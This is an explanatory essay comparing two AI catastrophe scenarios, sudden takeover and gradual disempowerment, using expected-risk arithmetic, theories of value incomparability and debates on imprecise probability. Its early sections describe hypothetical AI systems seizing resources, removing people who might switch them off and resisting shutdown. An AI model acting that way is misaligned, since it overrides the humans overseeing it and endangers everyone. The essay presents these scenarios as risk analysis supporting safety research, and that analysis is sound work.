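# Comparing AI risks that differ in kind: expected risk, several routes to failure, and uncertainty about how large each risk is

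## The question: two AI risks with no obvious common measure

Comparing risks means putting different dangers on one scale, so that people who cannot deal with all of them at once can decide where to start. Car accidents and house fires can easily be compared by deaths per year or financial losses. Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) have no similarly convenient scale. Researchers describe several ways advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and these differ in how they work, how fast they unfold, what they leave behind and what evidence supports them.

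The worked examples compare two of them. In route A, a sudden AI takeover, one very capable system with goals that its makers did not intend seizes control faster than anyone can respond. Suppose that this ends in extinction. In route B, a gradual loss of human control, firms, governments and ordinary people hand over work and decisions to AI bit by bit, until humans can no longer steer the institutions they live under or take the decisions back. The assumed probabilities are 10% for A and 20% for B. Like the other probabilities in the worked examples, these are illustrations, not estimates.

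B is twice as probable as A, but A kills everyone, while B could leave billions of people alive and even comfortable. To decide which risk is larger, we also need to judge how much worse A's outcome is than B's, and we can't get that from the probabilities.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The two risks come from a distinction Kasirzadeh (2024) drew in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity's potential never recovers. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence, a system that surpasses human abilities. Her main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers, factories and energy, and gets rid of the humans who might switch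 it off, because each step helps it make paperclips.

According to the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over the years and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single AI system poses an existential threat. Fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has reduced trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause markets to crash, riots follow, and countries busy with their own crises fail to organise a common response.

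Route B follows *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which describes a gradual loss of human influence that needs no final shock. Kasirzadeh's version ends in a collapse, so it contrasts less sharply with Route A. People influence large institutions explicitly, through means such as voting and consumer choice, and implicitly, because economies and states need human workers and human thinking to function. AI that replaces the workers and the thinking can weaken both kinds of influence.

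Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats both versions as "gradual loss of control" and compares them with the sudden kind on seven dimensions. The sudden and gradual risks match on only one, which is whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over onto others. Sudden loss of control has a single competent AI agent and a linear chain of causes, while the gradual kind has many agents, no intention behind it and a non-linear path. Chin's historical analogy for the sudden risk is the Chilean military coup of 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. His analogy for the gradual risk is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when a large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion from US share values in under half an hour. The crash took minutes, but the shift to automated trading behind it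 had taken years. Neither event helps much in estimating how often such failures occur, and Chin assigns no probability or severity to either risk.

The evidence for the two risks also differs in kind. The case for a sudden takeover (A) relies on two theoretical claims: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. Chin notes that people who make this case seldom spell out the physical steps to catastrophe, and argue instead that it is the default outcome once a superintelligence exists. The case for gradual loss of control (B) extends economic, cultural and political trends into the future, which seems closer to observation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the extension leaves out resistance: in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback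 only makes things worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. If he is right, the probability of B should come down, though he does not say how far. The objection weakens the case for A less, because a sudden takeover, once under way, leaves no time for opposition to form. So estimates of 10% for A and 20% for B may look alike, but they rest on different kinds of evidence.

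### Risk, route and factor

People sometimes disagree about which risk is greater because they mean different things by "risk". Kasirzadeh counts four uses of the word: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Someone who means probability alone will call B the greater risk, but someone who also counts the consequences may not. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) report in *AI-Related Risk* that the fourth sense dominates technical work, and that the European Union's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption that is very unlikely can carry less risk than a moderate one that is much more likely.

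A hazard, then, is a source of potential harm, such as an AI system with unintended goals. The probability of a harm is the chance, between 0 and 1, that it occurs in the period under discussion, and its severity is how bad it would be. Expected risk multiplies the two and adds up the results over all the possible harms:

expected risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

where p is the probability of each harm and s its severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of expert ratings, works this through on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Take a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic harm. Its expected severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55. The chart gives the chance of substantial harm or worse on a separate axis, here 50%. That is a sensible precaution, since nobody could guess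 from an average of 2.55 that there was a 5% chance of catastrophe in it.

In the working pair, each route has one harm, so each sum has one term: 0.10 × s_A for A and 0.20 × s_B for B. A has the larger expected risk exactly when its outcome is more than twice as bad as B's. Whether it is depends on how we value extinction against a future in which people survive without any say in it, and better forecasting will not settle that. For a related reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, which may coexist with survival and material prosperity. Sienicki and Sienicki write that these endpoints can overlap but are not equivalent.

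Calling both outcomes infinitely bad doesn't help compare them either. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) extend a standard risk formula by dividing by a society's ability to cope with an accident. For a permanent catastrophe that ability is zero, and they conclude that the risk is limitlessly great. The formula therefore makes both risks here limitless and can't rank them.

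A failure route is a causal chain that, if completed, would cause the catastrophe by itself. "The catastrophe" has to cover all three endpoints here, or A and B would not lead to the same thing. A risk factor is a condition that makes one or more failure routes more likely or more harmful but would not cause the catastrophe by itself.

Competitive pressure to deploy AI is a risk factor for both A and B. It can make A more likely if a developer that fears a rival's release cuts its testing short and puts out a system whose unintended goals nobody has noticed. It can make B more likely if a bank that requires human approval for every loan drops the requirement because it is losing business to banks that let AI decide. But competitive pressure alone doesn't cause either outcome, since companies can race to release well-behaved systems. A developer with no rivals can also still build a dangerous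 system. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competitive pressure as a diffuse contributing factor, along with safety culture and the resources of safety teams, and they warn against looking for one "root cause" of failure in a complex system.

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 forum essay, models catastrophes related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, as a tree of possibilities with a probability for each branch. The first fork gives a 60% chance of intense competition and a 40% chance of mild competition. The chance of a fast jump in AI capabilities is 50% if competition is intense and 30% if it is mild. The chance of misaligned AI (AI with unintended goals) is five to ten percentage points higher in each branch with intense competition than in the matching branch with mild competition. The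 essay treats such conditions as aggravating both loss-of-control catastrophes and others, mainly nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The tree shows how one factor can affect several routes to catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of how strong those effects are because all the inputs are best guesses.

Sienicki and Sienicki, by contrast, count competitive deployment as a separate pathway, alongside misalignment, misuse and organisational failure. That is a reasonable way to label where the trouble starts. But adding competition as a third route in a sum of probabilities would double-count every takeover and every gradual loss of control that competition had contributed to.

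### An argument for analysing both

Even if nobody can say which of the two risks is larger, it may make sense to work on both. The argument for this has four premises.

1. Any one failure route suffices for catastrophe.
2. The routes differ in kind, and neither is worse in every respect.
3. Their expected risks may be comparable in principle, but they are too uncertain to order reliably.
4. Analysing a route does not require knowing its rank.

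Therefore one may analyse both routes without ranking them.

This is a reconstruction from several discussions, and no single writer states it in full. Sienicki and Sienicki come close to parts of it. They decline to combine the pathways into one risk equation, give no probability of extinction, and ask for a separate argument for each step of each pathway. Kasirzadeh asks researchers to give the accumulative route equal attention, and her case does not depend on that route being more probable.

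The first premise describes what engineers call an OR gate, where the bad outcome occurs if at least one of several events occurs. It is true by the definition of a failure route, so the dispute is over whether A and B are failure routes. B is the more doubtful. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum reply to Kulveit and colleagues, objects instead that handing decisions to AI systems could be a very good outcome if the systems are aligned. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, disagrees in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that even AI that faithfully does what its operators want could leave humans without control of the future, because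 competition and other large social forces would still push that way. If the forum reply is right, B is a catastrophe only in some of the cases where it happens.

The second premise is only that each risk is worse than the other in some respects. A is faster and deadlier. B is more probable in the working pair, and by Chin's account it is harder to stop at the source because it starts from generally useful AI that people want. Two risks are incomparable if neither is greater and they are not equal, and this does not follow from the premise. If one flat is cheaper and another is closer to work, a tenant may still prefer one of them overall.

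Published guesses give the third premise some support. Duvenaud, who thinks the risk of gradual disempowerment is high, puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%, but that figure covers all routes to doom. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than catastrophe from misalignment or from extreme concentration of power. If A stayed at 10%, that ratio would put B at 1% instead of 20% and reverse their order. The 2023 essay gives 5.7% for existential catastrophe through loss of control and 6.0% for all other AGI-related kinds, but it gives no ranges, and a gap of 0.3 percentage points between two such guesses means very little. Single figures also don't show the variance of a person's beliefs about a risk, which is how widely those beliefs are spread.

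People still make the comparison. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in repeated rounds, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks on common scales of probability and severity. According to MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even if organisations and governments took cost-effective precautions. This counts in favour of the view that such risks are comparable in principle. But it does little to rank A and B, because the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a threshold far below an existential one.

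The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A mechanic can inspect the brakes and the steering without knowing which is more likely to fail, and Chin maps both kinds of loss of control step by step without using any probabilities. If somebody proved that B was the larger risk, the third premise would be false, but the fourth would still permit work on A. The first three premises add a reason to want both analyses and a reason not to wait for a ranking before starting. The conclusion only permits work on both routes. It doesn't imply that they deserve equal time, or that every conceivable route is worth studying.

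### Larger, worth studying, or next in line

The questions of which risk is larger, which should be studied, and which should get the next unit of effort can have different answers. Suppose for simplicity that A and B are equally severe, and that A has a probability of 10% and B 20%, so B is the larger risk. If a year's work by one team would lower A to 8% but B only to 19.5%, the next year of work should go to A, where it removes four times as much risk.

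*Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, rates each research area by "promise", which is importance multiplied by tractability, or how much progress effort can produce. Experts rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years, including access control and methods for extracting information that a model contains but does not output. Ranking by importance alone would have directed the money to areas where the experts expected it to achieve little.

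Whether to study a route is a separate question, because nobody knows how tractable a problem is until someone has looked into it. A small, obscure risk can deserve a first look ahead of a large one that hundreds of people already understand well. Kasirzadeh's call for equal attention answers this question but not the other two. The 2023 essay goes further and recommends that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, broaden its priorities to include AGI-related catastrophes other than loss of control, based on the finding that they are about as probable. Similar size alone would not be enough to support that recommendation, and the essay adds that Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to do the work because it already had grants in both AI and biosecurity.

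## Three ways in which risks can be incomparable

People who call a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control incomparable may mean any of three things: that each risk is worse than the other in some respect, that no exact amount of one harm would be as bad as the other, or that nobody can put an exact probability on one of the risks. Agreeing on how much each respect matters can settle the first problem, and better evidence can narrow the range of probabilities in the third, but neither will help with the second if there really is no such amount.

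Two risks are incomparable, in the sense used here, if neither is greater and they aren't equal. Andersson and Hsieh (2025, *Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) would call such risks "incommensurable". They keep "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation at all, a distinction that matters for one of the theories below. They also set aside cases in which one value trumps another. Someone who thinks that any chance of extinction is worse than any loss of control will always rank A as the greater risk, so that person doesn't find A and B incomparable.

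A comparison must also specify the respect in which things are compared. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, notes that the claim that Mozart is better than Michelangelo is incomplete until we know whether it is about chess, spelling or creativity. A is plainly greater in expected deaths than B, which may kill nobody. It is harder to say which risk is worse overall.

### Each risk is worse in some respect

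| Dimension | A: sudden takeover | B: gradual loss of control | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | B |
| Severity | Everyone dies | People survive without control | A |
| Reversibility | None | Some at first, none at the end | A |
| Speed | Too fast for a response | Years or decades | A |

One risk dominates another if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates, because B is more probable and A is worse on the other three dimensions. If A's probability rose to 20%, A would dominate B, and we could rank them without deciding how to weigh severity against probability.

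Ranking risks by dominance alone gives a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Even so, if risk A is greater than risk B, then B can't also be greater than A. And if A is greater than B and B is greater than a third risk C, then A must be greater than C. A complete order follows the same two rules, but every pair in it is either ranked or tied.

Any agreed exchange rate between the dimensions turns the partial order into a complete one. Suppose everyone agrees that extinction is three times as bad as B's outcome, which counts as 1 unit of harm. Then A's expected harm is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and B's is 0.20 × 1 = 0.2, so A is the greater risk. If extinction is only 1.5 times as bad, A's expected harm is 0.15 and B is the greater risk.

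The calculation leaves out speed and reversibility, probably rightly, because weighting either one separately would count it twice. A fast takeover is dangerous because nobody has time to stop it, and anyone who estimated the probability of A at 10% presumably took that into account. Irreversibility is part of what makes extinction so severe.

We can test for this kind of incomparability by fixing the weights and checking whether a ranking follows. If it does, the risks were incomparable only because nobody had chosen weights. But people can agree on weights for convenience without believing they are correct, and some pairs of harms may have no correct weights.

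### The harms have no exact exchange rate

The usual evidence for incomparability is the small-improvement argument, which philosophers use to show that two things are not equal even though neither seems better. Andersson and Hsieh retell Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two careers were exactly equal, a small pay rise for the lawyer would make the legal career better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to, which suggests that the careers are not equal.

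The same argument applies to harms. Let E be extinction and D a bleak version of B's outcome, in which people are alive and fed but have no say in anything and little to look forward to.

1. E is neither worse nor milder than D.
2. Let D− be the same as D, except that everyone gets one more day off a year. D− is slightly milder than D.
3. D− is still not milder than E.
4. If E and D were equally bad, anything milder than D would also be milder than E.
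5. So E and D are not equally bad.

Steps 1 and 5 imply that E is neither worse than D, nor milder, nor equally bad. Step 4 is hard to deny. If two suitcases weigh the same, anything lighter than one is lighter than the other. Steps 1 and 3 are the doubtful ones because they depend on judgments about a very unfamiliar case.

Many people will reject step 1 because they think extinction is worse than almost any life without control. A method from Broome (1997), *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, makes the claim easier to judge. Broome compares one fixed option with a chain of others. In one example, a government can preserve a rainforest or exploit it, and he varies the economic benefits of exploitation from minute to enormous. Preservation is better when the benefits are minute, exploitation is better when they are enormous, and in between there may be no clear answer.

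To test whether the two AI outcomes are incomparable in this way, we can suppose that they are equally likely, hold extinction fixed, and vary life under disempowerment from comfort to misery. Extinction is worse than disempowerment if life under disempowerment is comfortable, but disempowerment is worse if the misery is bad enough and permanent. If these two ranges meet at a single point, the harms are equal there, and a tiny change to either one makes one outcome worse than the other. If there is a wider range between them, the outcomes within it are incomparable, and a tiny change to either one still leaves neither worse than the other.

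### Ignorance, incomparability, parity or vagueness

The most ordinary explanation of the zone in the middle is ignorance. Either one outcome is worse or the two are exactly equally bad, but we can't tell which. If so, step 1 or step 3 is false and the argument fails.

Chang replies with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. You know how both taste, so it is hard to say what you don't know. We can't judge which of two careers is better with the same authority, so she adds the example of a hiring committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, collected outside opinions, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and anyone who attributes that verdict to ignorance has to explain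 why careful people would keep making the same mistake.

Her reply is less convincing for AI. Nobody has lived in a society that AI has disempowered, and no committee has studied one. We can stipulate the details of D, but we may still misjudge how bad it would be to live that way. Chang has another version of the argument that doesn't require a verdict on any particular case. In this version, the salary of one career rises from terrible to enormous, and we assume that a single dollar can't turn that career from worse than a rival into better. Then at some salary it must be neither better nor worse. It can't be equal there either, because fifty cents more would then make it better and fifty cents less would make it worse, which contradicts the assumption about a single dollar. The argument resembles the paradox in which no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, but Chang denies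 that it has the same flaw.

Raz accepts the conclusion as it stands. On his account, as Constantinescu (2011) states it in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, two things are incomparable if it is false that the first is better, false that it is worse, and false that they are equally good. Raz also thinks that people can have some goods only if they refuse to compare them with others. His example is an offer of money to leave one's spouse for a month. In his view, a person who would weigh companionship against money makes no mistake and may live a fulfilling life in other ways, but isn't capable of companionship. Someone could take a similar view of self-government and refuse to say how many lives it is worth.

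Chang agrees that all three comparisons are false in such cases, but thinks that a fourth relation, parity, can hold instead. Two things on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equal. She imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect. Talentlessi is clearly less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so every sculptor back up the line, including Michelangelo, must also be comparable with Mozart. Since neither Michelangelo nor Mozart is more creative and they are not equally creative, she concludes that they are on a par.

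In a 2009 reply, Boot rejects her premise about small differences and sides with Raz. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that "comparable with" is itself a vague term, which would make the line of sculptors another heap paradox. Even supporters of parity disagree about what it is. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026), a conference abstract, treats values as vectors, lists with one number for each dimension, and counts two things as on a par when each is better than the other in some respects. This definition is too broad, because it would count a cheap flat and a well-placed one as on a par even for a tenant who clearly preferred the cheap one. Wlodek Rabinowicz's definition, which Andersson and Hsieh describe, avoids this problem by counting two things as on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other.

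Parity also affects how we should define dominance. Suppose one risk dominates another if it is worse on one dimension and "not milder" on the rest, instead of "at least as bad". If extinction and disempowerment are on a par, B's outcome is not milder than A's. If we count only probability and severity, B would then dominate A because it is more probable, even though nobody could rank the two outcomes. The philosopher Brian Hedden shows that the corresponding principle in ethics, with "not worse" in place of "at least as good", produces cyclic rankings.

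Broome thinks that apparent incomparability is vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that D is worse than E. He argues that as we move along the chain from comfort towards misery, there seems to be no exact point at which disempowerment stops being milder than extinction. So close to that edge of the zone, it is false that disempowerment is worse, but neither true nor false that it is milder.

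Broome argues that this combination is impossible. Suppose a suburb must be named after the greater of two people, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is greater, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe, and Broome infers that Exe is greater. He calls this the collapsing principle. It follows that a zone in which all three comparisons are false would need perfectly sharp edges. Because such edges are hard to believe in, he concludes that the whole zone is vague.

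The collapsing principle is the weak point, and Gustafsson (2013) offers a counterexample to it. Broome himself, in the later chapter *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, says that two formal considerations favour vagueness but aren't conclusive. One can still believe in vagueness without the principle. Gustafsson and *The small improvement argument* (2008) both object that the judgments in steps 1 and 3 may be indeterminate rather than true, in which case the argument can't establish that E and D are incomparable. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, replies to Broome with a model that allows both, so the comparison between some pairs of harms could be vague while other pairs are incomparable.

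Tiny changes seem not to resolve the comparison under any of the four explanations, so the small-improvement test can't tell us which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what could resolve it. More thought or research might remove ignorance, and a decision might remove vagueness, as when a law fixes the age at which adulthood begins. According to Raz and Chang, there is no hidden ranking to discover, though Chang holds that a person can justifiably choose either of two things on a par.

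### The probabilities are imprecise

Now suppose that A and B would be equally bad, so that only their probabilities matter. A has a probability of 10%, and the most anyone can say about B is that its probability is between 5% and 35%. B would be the smaller risk at 5% and the larger at 35%, so neither is larger. They are not equal either, because if they were, lowering B's probability by one percentage point would make B the smaller risk. Lowering B's whole range by one point, to 4–34%, does not do that.

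This resembles the small-improvement argument, but here the incomparability comes from our beliefs about the world rather than our values. We can test for this by comparing risks with identical harms. If two risks would both kill everyone and we still can't rank them, the incomparability must come from their probabilities.

A range can be a reasonable response to poor evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. None of 18%, 54% or 91% seems like the right probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and it seems more honest to give a range such as 10% to 80%. Elga also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of certain long-range matters, including the future position of private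 wealth owners in society. The same seems true of the future position of humans in an economy run by AI.

Elga nevertheless argues that a perfectly rational person would always have exact, or "sharp", probabilities. He imagines offering a person two bets on a claim H, one right after the other. The person knows both bets are coming and cares only about money.

- The first bet loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
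- The second bet wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both must be a mistake. A person who assigns H an exact probability never makes this mistake, because at least one of the bets is always favourable. The first is favourable if the probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%.

If someone's probability for H is a range from 10% to 80%, each bet is worth taking at some probabilities in that range and not at others. A permissive rule makes such bets optional, so it permits refusing both. A strict rule can avoid this by using the midpoint, 45%. But that rule also assigns a value of exactly $45 to a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and someone whose evidence is too poor for an exact probability should be just as suspicious of an exact price.

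Another option is to let the first choice constrain the second. A person who refuses the first bet could become more confident in H, but refusing a bet is not evidence about H. She could plan to take the second bet, or we could call the pair of refusals irrational even though each refusal is fine by itself. Elga objects that the second bet has the same consequences whether or not she refused the first. Since she cares only about those consequences, she can't be rationally required to choose differently in the two cases.

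Defenders of imprecise probabilities have several replies to Elga. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that he assumes too much about rationality, and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a rule that values each option by its expected result under the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option with the highest value.

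Elga's own numbers show how such a defence can work. The first bet's worst-case expected result is −$5, if the probability is 80%, and the second's is −$7.50, if it is 10%, so a person who considered each bet in isolation would refuse both. A person who looks ahead takes both, because adding the second bet to the first guarantees her $5, while if she refuses the first she will refuse the second too and end up with nothing. Elga could still object that the rule sets an exact limit of $10 on what she should pay for the $100 ticket.

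Another reply, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts 2013), is that treating imprecise probability as a form of vagueness avoids Elga's argument altogether. The dispute continues and has practical consequences. A 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post linking to Elga's paper agrees that probabilities should be sharp. Its author therefore isn't worried by an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another, because that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

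Elga's conclusion would matter less for AI risk than it may seem to. It is about perfectly rational people, and he accepts that his argument doesn't affect theories of how imperfect people should use imprecise probabilities. He also allows that two rational people with the same evidence might hold different exact probabilities. So even if he is right, one forecaster could put B at 5% and another at 35%, and each could rank A and B but in opposite orders.

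An imprecise probability is easy to confuse with a precise spread over risk levels. B's risk level is the probability we would give it if we knew some fact we don't know now, such as how strongly institutions will resist handing over control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that this level is 5% and a 50% chance that it is 35%. Then B's probability is the mean, 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 35% = 20%, and B is a larger risk than A if they are equally severe. The spread affects other things, such as the value of finding out more, but we can still rank the two risks. Someone with an imprecise probability of 5–35% can't calculate a mean, because they have no weights for the numbers in the range.

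Risks can sometimes be ranked even when their probability ranges overlap. Suppose the probability of A is between 5% and 15%, and that of B is between 10% and 30%. If we know nothing else, A could be at 15% and B at 10%. But if both depend on the same unknown, so that B is always twice as probable as A, then B is the more probable risk across the whole range. Elga notes that sets of complete probability assignments represent imprecise belief better than intervals do. In this example, such a set can include the relationship between A and B, which the two intervals leave out.

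### Which kinds apply to A and B

The working pair has a conflict between dimensions if extinction is worse than B's outcome. If the two outcomes were equally bad, B would be the greater risk because it is more probable. The pair has no imprecise probabilities, because the example sets them at exactly 10% and 20%.

Whether extinction and disempowerment have an exact exchange rate depends on how we value them. Someone may be sure that extinction is worse and still have no exact answer to how much worse. If A is a 10% risk of extinction and B is a 20% risk of disempowerment, A is the greater risk when extinction is more than twice as bad. Someone who can say only that extinction is between 1.5 and 5 times as bad can't rank A and B, even if B is cut from 20% to 19.9%. Someone who puts it between 3 and 10 times as bad can rank A as greater, because that whole range is above two.

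Real estimates of B's probability are much less exact than 20%. That probability depends on how far present trends will run and how hard people will resist them, so a range such as 5–35% is easier to defend. If A stays at 10%, A is the greater risk across that whole range when extinction is more than 3.5 times as bad as B's outcome, and B is the greater risk across it when extinction is less than half as bad. Between those ratios, the order is unsettled. If A is also imprecise, say 1–20%, and the two probabilities can vary independently, A is certain to be greater only when extinction is more than 35 times as bad. Some people would put the ratio far above 35 because extinction also rules out every future generation. For them, A and B are comparable despite the imprecise probabilities and the lack of an exact exchange rate.

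## Whether expected values can compare risks that differ in kind

Comparing 0.10 × s_A with 0.20 × s_B requires values for the severities s_A and s_B on a single scale. If extinction and disempowerment have no exact exchange rate, these values may not exist.

### What the comparison needs

An expected-risk comparison needs a probability for each route to failure and a common scale of severity with a shared starting point. If a future without catastrophe has a loss of 0 and extinction has a loss of 1, the loss from disempowerment is some number x.

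Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, defines x by comparing certain disempowerment with a gamble that leads to extinction with probability p and otherwise to no catastrophe. The gamble is better if p is tiny, but most people would consider it worse if p is 1, which makes extinction certain. At some value of p in between, the two are equally bad, and that value is x. A person who thinks certain disempowerment is exactly as bad as a 30% chance of extinction has an x of 0.3.

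The theory guarantees such a point only by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Anyone who believes in incomparable harms has to reject this axiom. The theory can't simply drop it, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, because a utility function gives every outcome a real number. Any two real numbers are either equal or ordered, so a utility function can't represent incomparable outcomes.

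They also argue that completeness is too demanding for finite minds, because it requires preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes, and keeping them all consistent might take infinite computing power. A defender can reply that the axiom describes an ideal reasoner. Schoenfield's doubt in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014) is harder to answer this way, because it is about values themselves. She asks how many days of pleasant weather a mediocre piece of art is worth, and how many rabbits' lives it would be worth sacrificing to eradicate the common cold. She doesn't think these questions have exact answers. If there is no exact answer for disempowerment either, x is not a single number, and neither is the expected risk of B.

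### Whether severity cancels

We would not need x if A and B were equally severe. One argument for this is that both end in existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe is as bad as things can get. B would then be the larger risk because it is more probable.

The usual definition gives this some support. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. But outcomes in the same category can differ in how bad they are. A doctor may class two injuries as disabling even though one patient will walk with a stick and the other will be permanently bedridden.

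How nearly the severities cancel depends on how strictly we read "destruction". Suppose an outcome counts only if it destroys at least 90% of the future's potential value, so that x is at least 0.9. If B's probability stayed at 20%, its expected loss would be at least 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is larger than A's 0.10. But if only a quarter of the futures in which people lose control would lose that much value, the probability of an existential catastrophe through B is 5%, and A is larger. The disagreement about severity is then a disagreement about probability. The calculation also leaves out the other 15%, in which people lose control but less value is lost, although those futures may be bad too.

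Another problem is how to define the loss. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys possible definitions, including a loss of potential and a loss of expected value. The two can differ in route B. If AI systems run everything, treat people well and will never hand back control, humanity has lost its potential to shape its own future, as it would in extinction. But much of the value may remain, because billions of people are living good lives.

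The label "existential catastrophe" can cover both comfortable and miserable disempowerment, though their values may differ widely. Suppose, for illustration, that the future without catastrophe is worth 100 and extinction 0. If comfortable disempowerment is worth 60, the loss is 40, so x is 0.4 and B's expected loss is 0.08, less than A's 0.10. If miserable disempowerment is worth −50, the loss is 150, so x is 1.5 and B's expected loss is 0.30, more than A's.

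Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, distinguishes another kind of loss in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. She is replying to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who count an AI threat as existential if it risks total or partial extinction or seriously threatens people's autonomy. She objects that their definition leaves out wellbeing. AI systems that compete with people for resources could leave survivors with such poor lives that the result would be "on a par with" extinction or widespread loss of autonomy. If she means roughly as bad, x is near 1 for that version of B. If she means parity in Chang's sense, the outcomes are not equally bad, so their severities don't cancel.

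Readers also can't always tell which of these outcomes a published probability covers. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. He concentrates on takeover and mentions a slow slide into a future that AI controls as a different threat, but it is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes that slide. Someone who used his figure for takeover and added a separate figure for the slow slide might be counting part of the second risk twice.

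### How bad disempowerment would have to be

Without the shortcut, A's expected loss is 0.10 and B's is 0.20x, so B is worse in expectation only if x is greater than 0.5. By the gamble that defines x, certain disempowerment would have to be worse than a 50% chance of extinction.

Many people won't be able to say whether it is, but they may still be able to rule out some answers. Suppose someone is sure that a 100% chance of disempowerment would be at least as bad as a 20% chance of extinction and no worse than a 100% chance of extinction, but can't narrow it down further. Every x from 0.2 to 1 is then admissible. The table keeps A at 10% and varies the probability of B.

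| Probability of B | B's expected loss if x = 0.2 | B's expected loss if x = 1 | Larger risk (A's expected loss is 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.016 | 0.08 | A |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.20 | Depends on x |
| 45% | 0.09 | 0.45 | Depends on x |
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.60 | B |

If B has a probability of 60%, it is the larger risk for every value of x in this person's range, so she can rank the two risks without knowing exactly how bad disempowerment is. At 8%, A is larger for every value. Between 10% and 50%, the ranking depends on x, so she can't rank them. If more thought narrowed her range to 0.4–0.8, she would be unable to rank them only when B's probability was between 12.5% and 25%.

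If values are vague, the lower limit of 0.2 on the admissible range is probably vague too. That matters little at 60%, since B remains the larger risk as long as x is above about 0.17. At 51%, though, lowering the limit to just 0.19 would mean that B was no longer the larger risk across the whole range. For people who think that x could be as low as 0.01 because of future generations, even 60% is far too low to settle which risk is larger.

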